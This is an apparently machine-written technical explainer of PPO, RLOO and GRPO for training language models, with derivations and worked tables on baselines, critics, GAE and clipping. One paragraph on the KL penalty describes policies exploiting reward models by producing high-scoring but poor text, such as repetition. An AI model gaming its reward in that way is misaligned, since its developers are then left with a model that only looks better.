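# How PPO, RLOO and GRPO train language models, and why their learning signal depends on the spread of rewards

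## Training a language model on rewards: the basic policy gradient

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning algorithms. Developers use them to train large language models further after the initial training on text. In all three, the model writes several answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make better-rated answers more likely. The adjustment depends mostly on how the ratings differ from one another, and much less on how high they are. The model therefore learns little from a question whose answers all get similar ratings, even if every answer is bad.

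### Prompts, responses and the training loop

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The complete output is a response $y$. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) set out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*:

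$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before the $t$-th. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The policy here is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt.

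Each training step takes a batch of prompts, samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and uses the scores to make a small change to the parameters. The next step repeats this with the changed policy. Training usually takes thousands of batches or more (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It starts from a capable model that developers have normally fine-tuned on example answers, and they keep a frozen copy of this model as a reference. Because the responses are sampled from the policy itself, a response that the policy practically never generates contributes nothing to training, however good it would be.

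### Two sources of reward

For many tasks nobody can write down a rule that picks out a good answer. Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses the better one. To these choices they fit a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

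$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between the two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scored response, and a gap of 0.1 to 52.5%. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted preference. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, since people compare only responses to the same prompt. Training a language model against a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential example, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

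Rewards are easier to obtain in mathematics and programming, where a program called a verifier can check the response. It compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, though some developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Without partial credit, the average reward on a prompt is the policy's success rate $p$, the probability that its response is right. This approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became prominent with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

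Scores from a reward model vary continuously, so two different responses rarely get exactly the same score, though their scores may be very close. Exact ties are common with a verifier.

### The objective and the KL penalty

Either way, training aims at a high average reward without letting the policy stray too far from where it began. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective in the standard form:

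$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the reward, $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows when the policy often produces text that is improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

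The KL penalty exists because a reward model only approximates human judgment. A policy trained hard enough against it drifts toward responses that score well for the wrong reasons; Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language and runs of special characters. He also describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, fitted one reward model to each half, then trained a policy against the first model and tracked its scores on both. At around 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, but many developers who train reasoning models with verifiers had switched it off, presumably because a check of the final answer is harder to exploit.

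The policy that maximizes this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ (Zeng et al.). For any two responses, this optimal policy multiplies their odds under the reference model by $e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}$. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta=0.5$, that factor is about 7.4. If all responses earn the same reward, the factor is 1 and the optimal policy is the reference model. But the formula describes only where training would end. With a small enough $\beta$, even a slight gap in rewards implies a large change at the optimum, yet training may take a very long time to get there because its speed depends on the gradient.

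### Deriving the gradient

Training raises $J$ by gradient ascent: compute the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which $J$ rises fastest as the parameters change, and move the parameters a small step that way. Take a single prompt and leave the penalty aside for a moment. The expected reward is a sum over all possible responses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

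The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$; only its probability does. So the gradient is

$$\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can add this up. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes roughly $10^{510}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Sampling does not help directly either, because sampling estimates averages in which each response counts in proportion to its probability, and the probabilities no longer stand in the sum as weights. A step from elementary calculus puts them back. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, hence $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and substituting this yields

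$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the score vector of the response, points in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. (The name comes from statistics and is unrelated to the scores of a reward model.) The gradient of the expected reward is the expected value of the reward times the score vector. We can estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each score vector by its response's reward, and averaging the results. This is the REINFORCE estimator, named after the family of algorithms that Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*.

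The formula doesn't differentiate the reward, so a verifier can be any program, including a unit test. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so the score vector of a response is the sum of its tokens' score vectors. REINFORCE multiplies each of them by the same reward, which is crude because when a long solution ends in a wrong answer, its correct steps get the same weight as the mistake.

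### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose a reward model gives one response a 5 and another a 4. Both rewards are positive, so REINFORCE makes whichever response it samples more likely, even the worse one. Averaged over many samples, the gradient estimate is correct and favors the better response, but any single estimate can be far off. Subtracting a reference value $b$, called the baseline, from each reward can reduce this error. Han and Hu (2026) state in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, for the average to stay correct, $b$ must be independent of the response whose reward it adjusts, given the prompt.

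The proof takes one line. The baseline changes the expected gradient by $-b$ times the average score vector, and that average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely, and the score vectors cancel on average. The baseline may therefore depend on the prompt and on other responses that the policy wrote independently to the same prompt, but not on the response itself. If $b=R(x,y)$, for example, every term would be zero and the model would learn nothing. *KL for a KL* (2026) applies the same argument to one token at a time, which allows the baseline to depend on the text written so far.

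The identity also lets us include the KL penalty by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the reward and proceeding as before. Unlike an ordinary reward, this quantity depends on $\theta$, but the extra term in the gradient is $\beta$ times the average score vector, which is zero.

A policy with only two possible responses shows how a baseline helps. Response A has reward 5, response B has reward 4, and a single parameter $\theta$ sets A's probability to $q=\sigma(\theta)$. With one parameter, the score vectors are single numbers, $1-q$ for A and $-q$ for B, and the true gradient is $q(1-q)(5-4)$, which is 0.25 at $q=0.5$. Without a baseline, the estimate from one sampled response is $5\times0.5=2.5$ for A and $4\times(-0.5)=-2$ for B. These average to 0.25, but each is off by 2.25, and half the time the update goes in the wrong direction. If we subtract the average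 reward, 4.5, the estimate becomes $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for A and $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$ for B, so either sample gives the exact gradient.

This perfect result is specific to the toy example, and even here the average reward is not always the best baseline. At $q=0.8$, the true gradient is 0.16 and the average reward is 4.8. The typical (root-mean-square) error of a one-sample estimate is 1.68 with no baseline and 0.24 with a baseline of 4.8. It reaches zero only with a baseline of 4.2. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) gives the general rule that the least noisy baseline is an average of the rewards that weights each response by the squared length of its score vector. B, the rarer response, has the longer score vector, so the optimal baseline is closer to B's reward than the plain average is. The plain average is simpler and removes most of the error in this example.

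The baseline also matters because reward models' scores have no natural zero. Adding 100 to both rewards in the example changes neither the predicted human preferences nor the true gradient, but it makes the estimate's error far larger if there is no baseline. Subtracting an average reward avoids this because the constant cancels.

### Reward spread and gradient noise

Two different quantities in this subject are called variance, and Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing them.

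Reward spread concerns the rewards. It is the standard deviation of the reward among the responses that a policy writes to one prompt:

$$\text{reward spread}=\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]}$$

The square of the spread, the reward variance, equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled responses, so the spread measures how far apart the rewards of typical responses are. It depends on both the policy and the source of the reward. Even if a reward model scores excellent responses far above terrible ones, the spread will be tiny if the policy writes only mediocre responses. The spread also depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles it.

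Gradient noise is the random error in a gradient estimate that comes from using a finite number of responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) splits the mean squared error of an estimate from $B$ responses into the squared bias and a variance $V/B$. The bias is systematic error, which more sampling does not remove; REINFORCE with a permissible baseline has none. The variance shrinks as the batch grows, so halving the typical random error takes four times as many responses. More sampling does not change the spread of the policy's rewards. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a baseline doesn't either, although it lowers the variance of the gradient estimates.

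The two quantities change separately in the toy policy at $q=0.5$. The noise column gives the typical error of an estimate from a single response.

| Rewards of A and B | Baseline | Reward spread | True gradient | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | none | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 and 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4.5 and 4.5 | none | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

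Reducing gradient noise always helps, but reducing the spread of rewards can remove the learning signal. In the lower half of the table, the rewards don't vary, so there is nothing to learn, yet the estimate without a baseline still moves the parameters at random.

In real training runs, noise makes up much of the measured gradient. The length of a gradient estimate falls as $B^{-1/2}$ with batch size $B$ if the estimate is mostly noise, but hardly changes if it is mostly signal. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of −0.471 for PPO at batch sizes from 256 to 2,048. Over that eightfold increase, the fitted length falls to about 38% of its starting value, compared with 35% for pure noise.

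### From rewards to advantages

The number that multiplies a score vector, usually the reward minus a baseline, is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. With $A_i$ for the advantage of the $i$-th of $N$ sampled responses, the basic update follows

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

PPO, RLOO and GRPO all build on this expression. According to Lambert, such algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantages, and also in how they limit the size of each update. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far. RLOO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. GRPO also samples a group, but it subtracts the whole group's average reward from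 each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

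## PPO: a learned critic and clipped updates

OpenAI researchers first developed PPO to control simulated robots and play Atari games. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) aimed to match the reliability of an earlier method, trust region policy optimization, with much simpler code. OpenAI then applied PPO to language models, at first for narrow tasks such as summarizing text and later for following general instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not been trained to follow instructions. Most early RLHF projects also used PPO.

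One PPO step samples responses and turns each response's score into a reward for every token. It compares these rewards with the critic's predictions to get an advantage for every token, then updates the policy several times on the same responses.

### Sampling responses and rewarding tokens

PPO needs only one response per prompt because the critic supplies the baseline. Each InstructGPT batch held 512 responses, and the policy generated about 256,000 responses over the whole run, or roughly eight per prompt.

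PPO treats each token as a separate decision with its own reward. For a response of $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}R(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the batch. The score for the whole response arrives at the last token, while the KL penalty falls on every token, an arrangement that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as usual. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.6, the reference model gave it 0.3, and $\beta=0.05$, the token costs $0.05\times\ln 2\approx0.035$. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model earns a small bonus.

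These penalties are usually small next to the score. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilds an OpenAI summarization experiment as open-source code, shows a response with a reward of 4.50 at its last token and only KL penalties before it. If a response hits the length limit before reaching an end marker, their program replaces the reward model's output with a fixed reward of −1. The reward model learned to score only finished responses, so its output for an unfinished one means little.

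### Training the critic

The critic is usually a second language model whose output layer gives one number at each position. It uses the prompt and the text before token $t$ to make a prediction, $V_t$, of the total reward still to come. With a verifier and no KL penalty, the ideal $V_t$ is the probability that the policy, continuing from that text, will finish with a right answer, so it should rise after a useful step and fall after a mistake.

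Training fits the predictions to what actually followed, by minimizing the squared error

$$L_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(x,y_{<t})-\hat V_t\big)^2\Big],\qquad \hat V_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. An accurate critic is hard to get this way. Each response brings a single score, and the critic must work out from many such scores how promising every unfinished text is.

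Ouyang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both started the critic as a copy of the reward model. This gives the critic some information about what people prefer, but a reward model is trained to score only the end of a response. When Huang and colleagues printed one reward model's output at each token of a summary, it was between about −4.5 and −7 at the first six tokens and 0.65 at the end marker. A critic that starts with these outputs underestimates the final reward by 5 or more at those early tokens. Huang and colleagues still recommend starting this way, citing earlier work in which it improved the first policy updates.

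### Generalized advantage estimation

To judge a single token, PPO looks at how the prediction changes when the policy adds it. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t,\qquad V_{T+1}=0$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes distant rewards count for less. For language models $\gamma$ is almost always 1, because the score applies to the whole response and, as Lambert argues, there is no good reason to give early tokens less credit for it. With $\gamma=1$ and no KL penalty, $\delta_t$ is the change in the expected score from before token $t$ to after it.

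A single temporal-difference error relies heavily on the critic. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) introduced in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up the errors from token $t$ onward with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$, the advantage is the token's own error, $\delta_t$. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the total reward from token $t$ onward minus $V_t$. Implementations compute the advantages backward from the last token, using $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$.

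Suppose a verifier marks a three-token response correct, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The critic predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.4 before the third.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction $V_t$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=1$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
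| Advantage at $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Advantage at $\lambda=0$ | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

The second token lowered the predicted chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4. It still gets a positive advantage at $\lambda=1$, because the answer turned out right, but it gets a negative one at $\lambda=0$. If the critic is accurate, the token was a mistake, and a small $\lambda$ makes it detectable from one response, while $\lambda=1$ would require many. But a small $\lambda$ can also give a good token a negative advantage if the critic is wrong.

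With $\gamma=1$ and a reward only at the end, collecting the terms in the GAE formula gives

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_{t+k}+\lambda^{T-t}R-V_t$$

GAE compares $V_t$ with a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual reward. When $\lambda=1$, the later predictions drop out and the critic contributes only $V_t$, which is a valid baseline because it depends only on the text before token $t$. An inaccurate critic then makes the gradient estimate noisier but, as Schulman and colleagues proved, leaves it correct on average. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also contains predictions the critic makes from text that includes token $t$. Errors in those predictions can make one token look better than another, which biases the gradient, but the estimate is usually less noisy.

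In the 2015 experiments with simulated robots, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best, and Huang and colleagues used 0.95 for summaries. The robots received a reward at every time step, but a language model receives most of its reward at the end, and that final reward has weight $\lambda^{T-t}$ in the advantage of token $t$. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is about 0.07 for the first token of a 53-token summary. For the first token of a 1,000-token solution it is about $10^{-22}$, so that token's advantage depends entirely on the critic.

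One remedy is to raise $\lambda$ with the length of the response. Wei and colleagues describe how VAPO, a critic-based method for training reasoning models, sets $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha T)$. For long responses, the actual reward then keeps a weight of at least about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ at every token, which is 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$ and 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$. Some developers also use different values of $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages and the critic's training targets. Wei and colleagues set the critic's to 1, which gives the target $\hat V_t$ above.

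PPO computes the advantages for each new batch before training the critic on it. If the critic were trained first and fitted the new responses perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from those responses.

### Normalizing advantages over the batch

Most PPO programs then rescale the advantages. They subtract the mean $\mu$ over all tokens in the batch and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

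$$\tilde A_t=\frac{\hat A_t-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+10^{-8}}}$$

The small constant, taken from Huang and colleagues' code, prevents division by zero. Lambert calls this step optional but stabilizing, while *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that it is considered important in TRL, an open-source training library.

Normalization keeps the size of the updates roughly independent of the reward model's scale. If every reward and every prediction doubled, the normalized advantages would stay the same. At $\lambda=1$, subtracting the mean also removes any error that all the critic's predictions share. At smaller $\lambda$, it removes only part of this error, because the error shifts the advantages of late tokens more than those of early ones.

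Since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the whole batch, normalization preserves differences in the scale of advantages between prompts. Suppose half the tokens in a batch belong to a prompt with advantages of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and the other half to a prompt with advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 in equal numbers. The standard deviation is 0.71, so normalization turns these values into ±1.41 and ±0.14. The second prompt's advantages are still a tenth the size of the first's. GRPO removes this difference by dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation.

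Normalizing the rewards themselves is a separate option. Huang and colleagues tried it and got shorter summaries, which their AI judge preferred less often.

### Several clipped updates

Generating responses is slow, so PPO uses each batch for more than one update. Huang and colleagues made four passes over every batch. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass but split the batch into eight parts, with an update after each. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

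$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

which is above 1 if training has made the token more likely since the policy wrote it. Multiplying the advantage by this ratio reweights the old samples toward the current policy. By itself, though, the product $\rho_t\hat A_t$ rewards ever larger changes, because with a positive advantage it keeps growing as the token becomes more likely. PPO therefore maximizes a clipped version:

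$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The function $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. A common choice is $\varepsilon=0.2$. If the program normalizes the advantages, $\tilde A_t$ replaces $\hat A_t$.

Consider a token that had a probability of 0.30 when the policy wrote it.

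| Advantage | Probability now | $\rho_t$ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | more likely |
| +0.5 | 0.33 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | more likely |
| +0.5 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.21 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | less likely |
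| −0.5 | 0.39 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | less likely |

The gradient is zero only when a token's probability has already risen more than 20% with a positive advantage, or fallen more than 20% with a negative one. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the update can still bring it back. Without the minimum, the clipped term would have zero gradient past 20% in either direction, and a probability that had moved that far the wrong way would stay there.

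Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy moves, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can push this token past 0.36. The limit is also proportional to a token's starting probability. A token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping takes effect, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. A later method called DAPO raises the upper limit for this reason.

At the first update on a batch, the current policy and the old one are identical, so every ratio is 1, well inside the range, and the gradient of $\rho_t$ equals the token's score vector. The first update is therefore the basic policy gradient with GAE advantages. Clipping has no effect on it, so a developer who makes only one update per batch could leave the clip out. In practice, the ratio can start slightly off 1 because the generation and training software often compute slightly different probabilities.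 Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and would change the probabilities from one pass to the next.

The original evidence for clipping comes from small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon=0.2$ averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty between the old and new policies averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39; the average is negative because of one task, where training ended far below a random policy. The exact ranking may not carry over to language models, but reusing a batch without limiting how far the policy moves is probably dangerous for them too.

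### When all responses earn the same reward

Suppose every response to a prompt earns the same reward $c$ and there is no KL penalty. An accurate critic predicts $c$ at every position, and the reward at the last token matches that prediction, so every temporal-difference error is zero. All advantages are then zero before normalization, for any $\lambda$, whether $c$ is the score of a perfect answer or a terrible one. Clipping doesn't change this, because a zero advantage multiplied by any ratio is still zero.

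Real critics make errors. Suppose every response is wrong, so $c=0$, but the critic predicts a 30% chance of success at every token. At $\lambda=1$, every token gets an advantage of −0.3, so PPO makes the sampled response less likely, whichever response it was. Averaged over all the responses the policy might write, these pushes cancel because $V_t$ is a permissible baseline, and they would cancel even if the predictions varied between positions. But a batch may contain only one response to the prompt, so the pushes cancel over many steps at best, and until then the prompt adds noise to the gradient but no signal.

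At smaller $\lambda$, the pushes may not cancel even on average. Suppose the first of two tokens is A or B with equal probability, and the answer is wrong either way. Also suppose the critic predicts 0.2 at the start, 0.4 after A and 0 after B.

| First token | Prediction after it | Its advantage at $\lambda=1$ | Its advantage at $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

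At $\lambda=1$ both tokens get the same advantage, and the expected update is zero. At $\lambda=0.5$ the critic's mistake alone makes the policy learn to choose A more often, exactly as if A earned 0.2 more reward than B.

At $\lambda=0.95$ the gap in this example shrinks to 0.02, but it grows if the response is longer and the critic's error persists. If the critic keeps predicting 0.4 for 40 tokens after A, and 0 for 40 tokens after B, the gap is 0.35, close to the full error.

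Even a critic error that is the same at every position can bias the update if responses differ in length. Suppose no response earns any reward and the critic overestimates every position by 0.3. Only the last temporal-difference error is then non-zero, and its effect fades toward the start of the response. At $\lambda=0.95$, a token with 20 more tokens to come gets an advantage of −0.11, and one with 40 to come gets −0.04. Choices that lead to longer responses therefore get a smaller penalty, so on average the update favors length. An underestimate favors short responses for the same reason.

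These prompts still train the critic, so its predictions move toward $c$ and the false advantages shrink. Normalization also limits the damage by keeping small advantages small when other prompts in the batch have large ones. But if nearly every prompt in a batch has equal rewards, the standard deviation comes mostly from critic error. With a standard deviation of 0.01, normalization multiplies the errors by 100, and the policy takes a step of ordinary size based on almost no information.

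With a KL penalty, responses with equal scores can still receive different penalties, so some true advantages remain nonzero even with a perfect critic. These advantages pull the policy back toward the reference model but don't indicate which answer is better.

### What the critic costs

RLHF with PPO involves up to four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. The reference and reward models only need to run, and Huang and colleagues moved both out of GPU memory when training their largest policy, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The critic also has to be trained, which takes extra memory for gradients and optimizer state. With a common setup of 16-bit weights and gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights and the Adam optimizer, training takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A critic with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, compared with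 14 for a model of the same size that only needs to run.

A critic can be smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter critic for all their policies, including the one with 175 billion parameters. A larger critic would have required much more compute, and their 175-billion-parameter reward models trained less stably, which made them poor starting points for a critic.

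According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1 achieved strong reasoning with GRPO. The developers cited critics' memory use, added code complexity and unreliable value predictions. Strong results reported for newer critic-based methods have revived interest in PPO's approach.

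## RLOO: the other responses as the baseline

RLOO needs several responses to each prompt instead of a critic. A batch of 512 responses can cover 512 prompts with one response each, but only 128 with four each.

### The estimator

For a prompt $x$, RLOO samples a group of $G\ge2$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ independently from the current policy. If $R_i$ is the reward of the $i$-th response, its baseline and advantage are

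$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad A_i=R_i-b_i$$

and the gradient estimate for the prompt is

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Training averages this over the prompts in the batch. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, as Lambert notes of methods without a critic.

The advantage $A_i$ is also the average of the differences $R_i-R_j$ over the other responses, so only gaps between rewards matter. With two responses, the estimate is

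$$\hat g=\tfrac12\,(R_1-R_2)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

This makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, in proportion to the gap.

### Why the estimate is correct on average

Write $s_i$ for the score vector of $y_i$. The expected value of the estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_i s_i]-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{E}[R_j s_i]\Big)$$

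Each $\mathbb{E}[R_i s_i]$ is the true gradient of the expected reward, by the REINFORCE derivation. In the second term, $R_j$ and $s_i$ come from two independently sampled responses, so the expectation of their product is the product of their expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_j s_i]=\mathbb{E}[R_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s_i]=0$$

It is zero because score vectors average to zero. The expected estimate is therefore the true gradient for any group size from two upward.

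The proof assumes that $R_j$ doesn't depend on $y_i$. That holds when a reward model or verifier scores each response separately. But some developers keep the policy's output varied by adding a bonus for responses that differ from the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally good responses. Each earns 2.4 if they differ and 0.8 if they are the same. Both advantages are zero in either case, so the bonus doesn't affect the update.

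They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions, using two samples per question and advantages proportional to RLOO's. The model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they instead credited each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, the error fell to 0.08.

### Subtracting the group mean instead

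Many programs subtract the mean $\mu$ of the whole group, including the response's own reward. This seems to break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response it adjusts. But the rewards in the group add up to $G\mu=R_i+(G-1)b_i$, and so

$$R_i-\mu=R_i-\frac{R_i+(G-1)b_i}{G}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

Subtracting the group mean gives the leave-one-out advantage times $(G-1)/G$, which is 1/2 for two responses, 3/4 for four and 15/16 for sixteen. If all groups have the same size, this factor is the same for every response, so it shortens the update without changing its direction. A change of learning rate can offset this, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The factor cancels if the program also divides the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) includes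 a proof that both baselines then give identical advantages.

Substituting the group mean into the RLOO estimator gives

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-\mu)\,s_i$$

*Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models* (Titsias and Shi, 2021) identifies this estimator as the usual unbiased estimate of the covariance between the reward and the score vector. The $G-1$ in the denominator is the same correction statisticians use when estimating a variance from a sample.

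### Four responses, worked through

Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.5. The last two columns show the case where a different reward model ranks the responses the same way but puts all four rewards ten times closer to the mean.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage | Squeezed reward | Advantage after squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
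| 0.9 | 0.367 | 0.533 | 0.54 | 0.0533 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.533 | −0.133 | 0.49 | −0.0133 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.47 | −0.04 |

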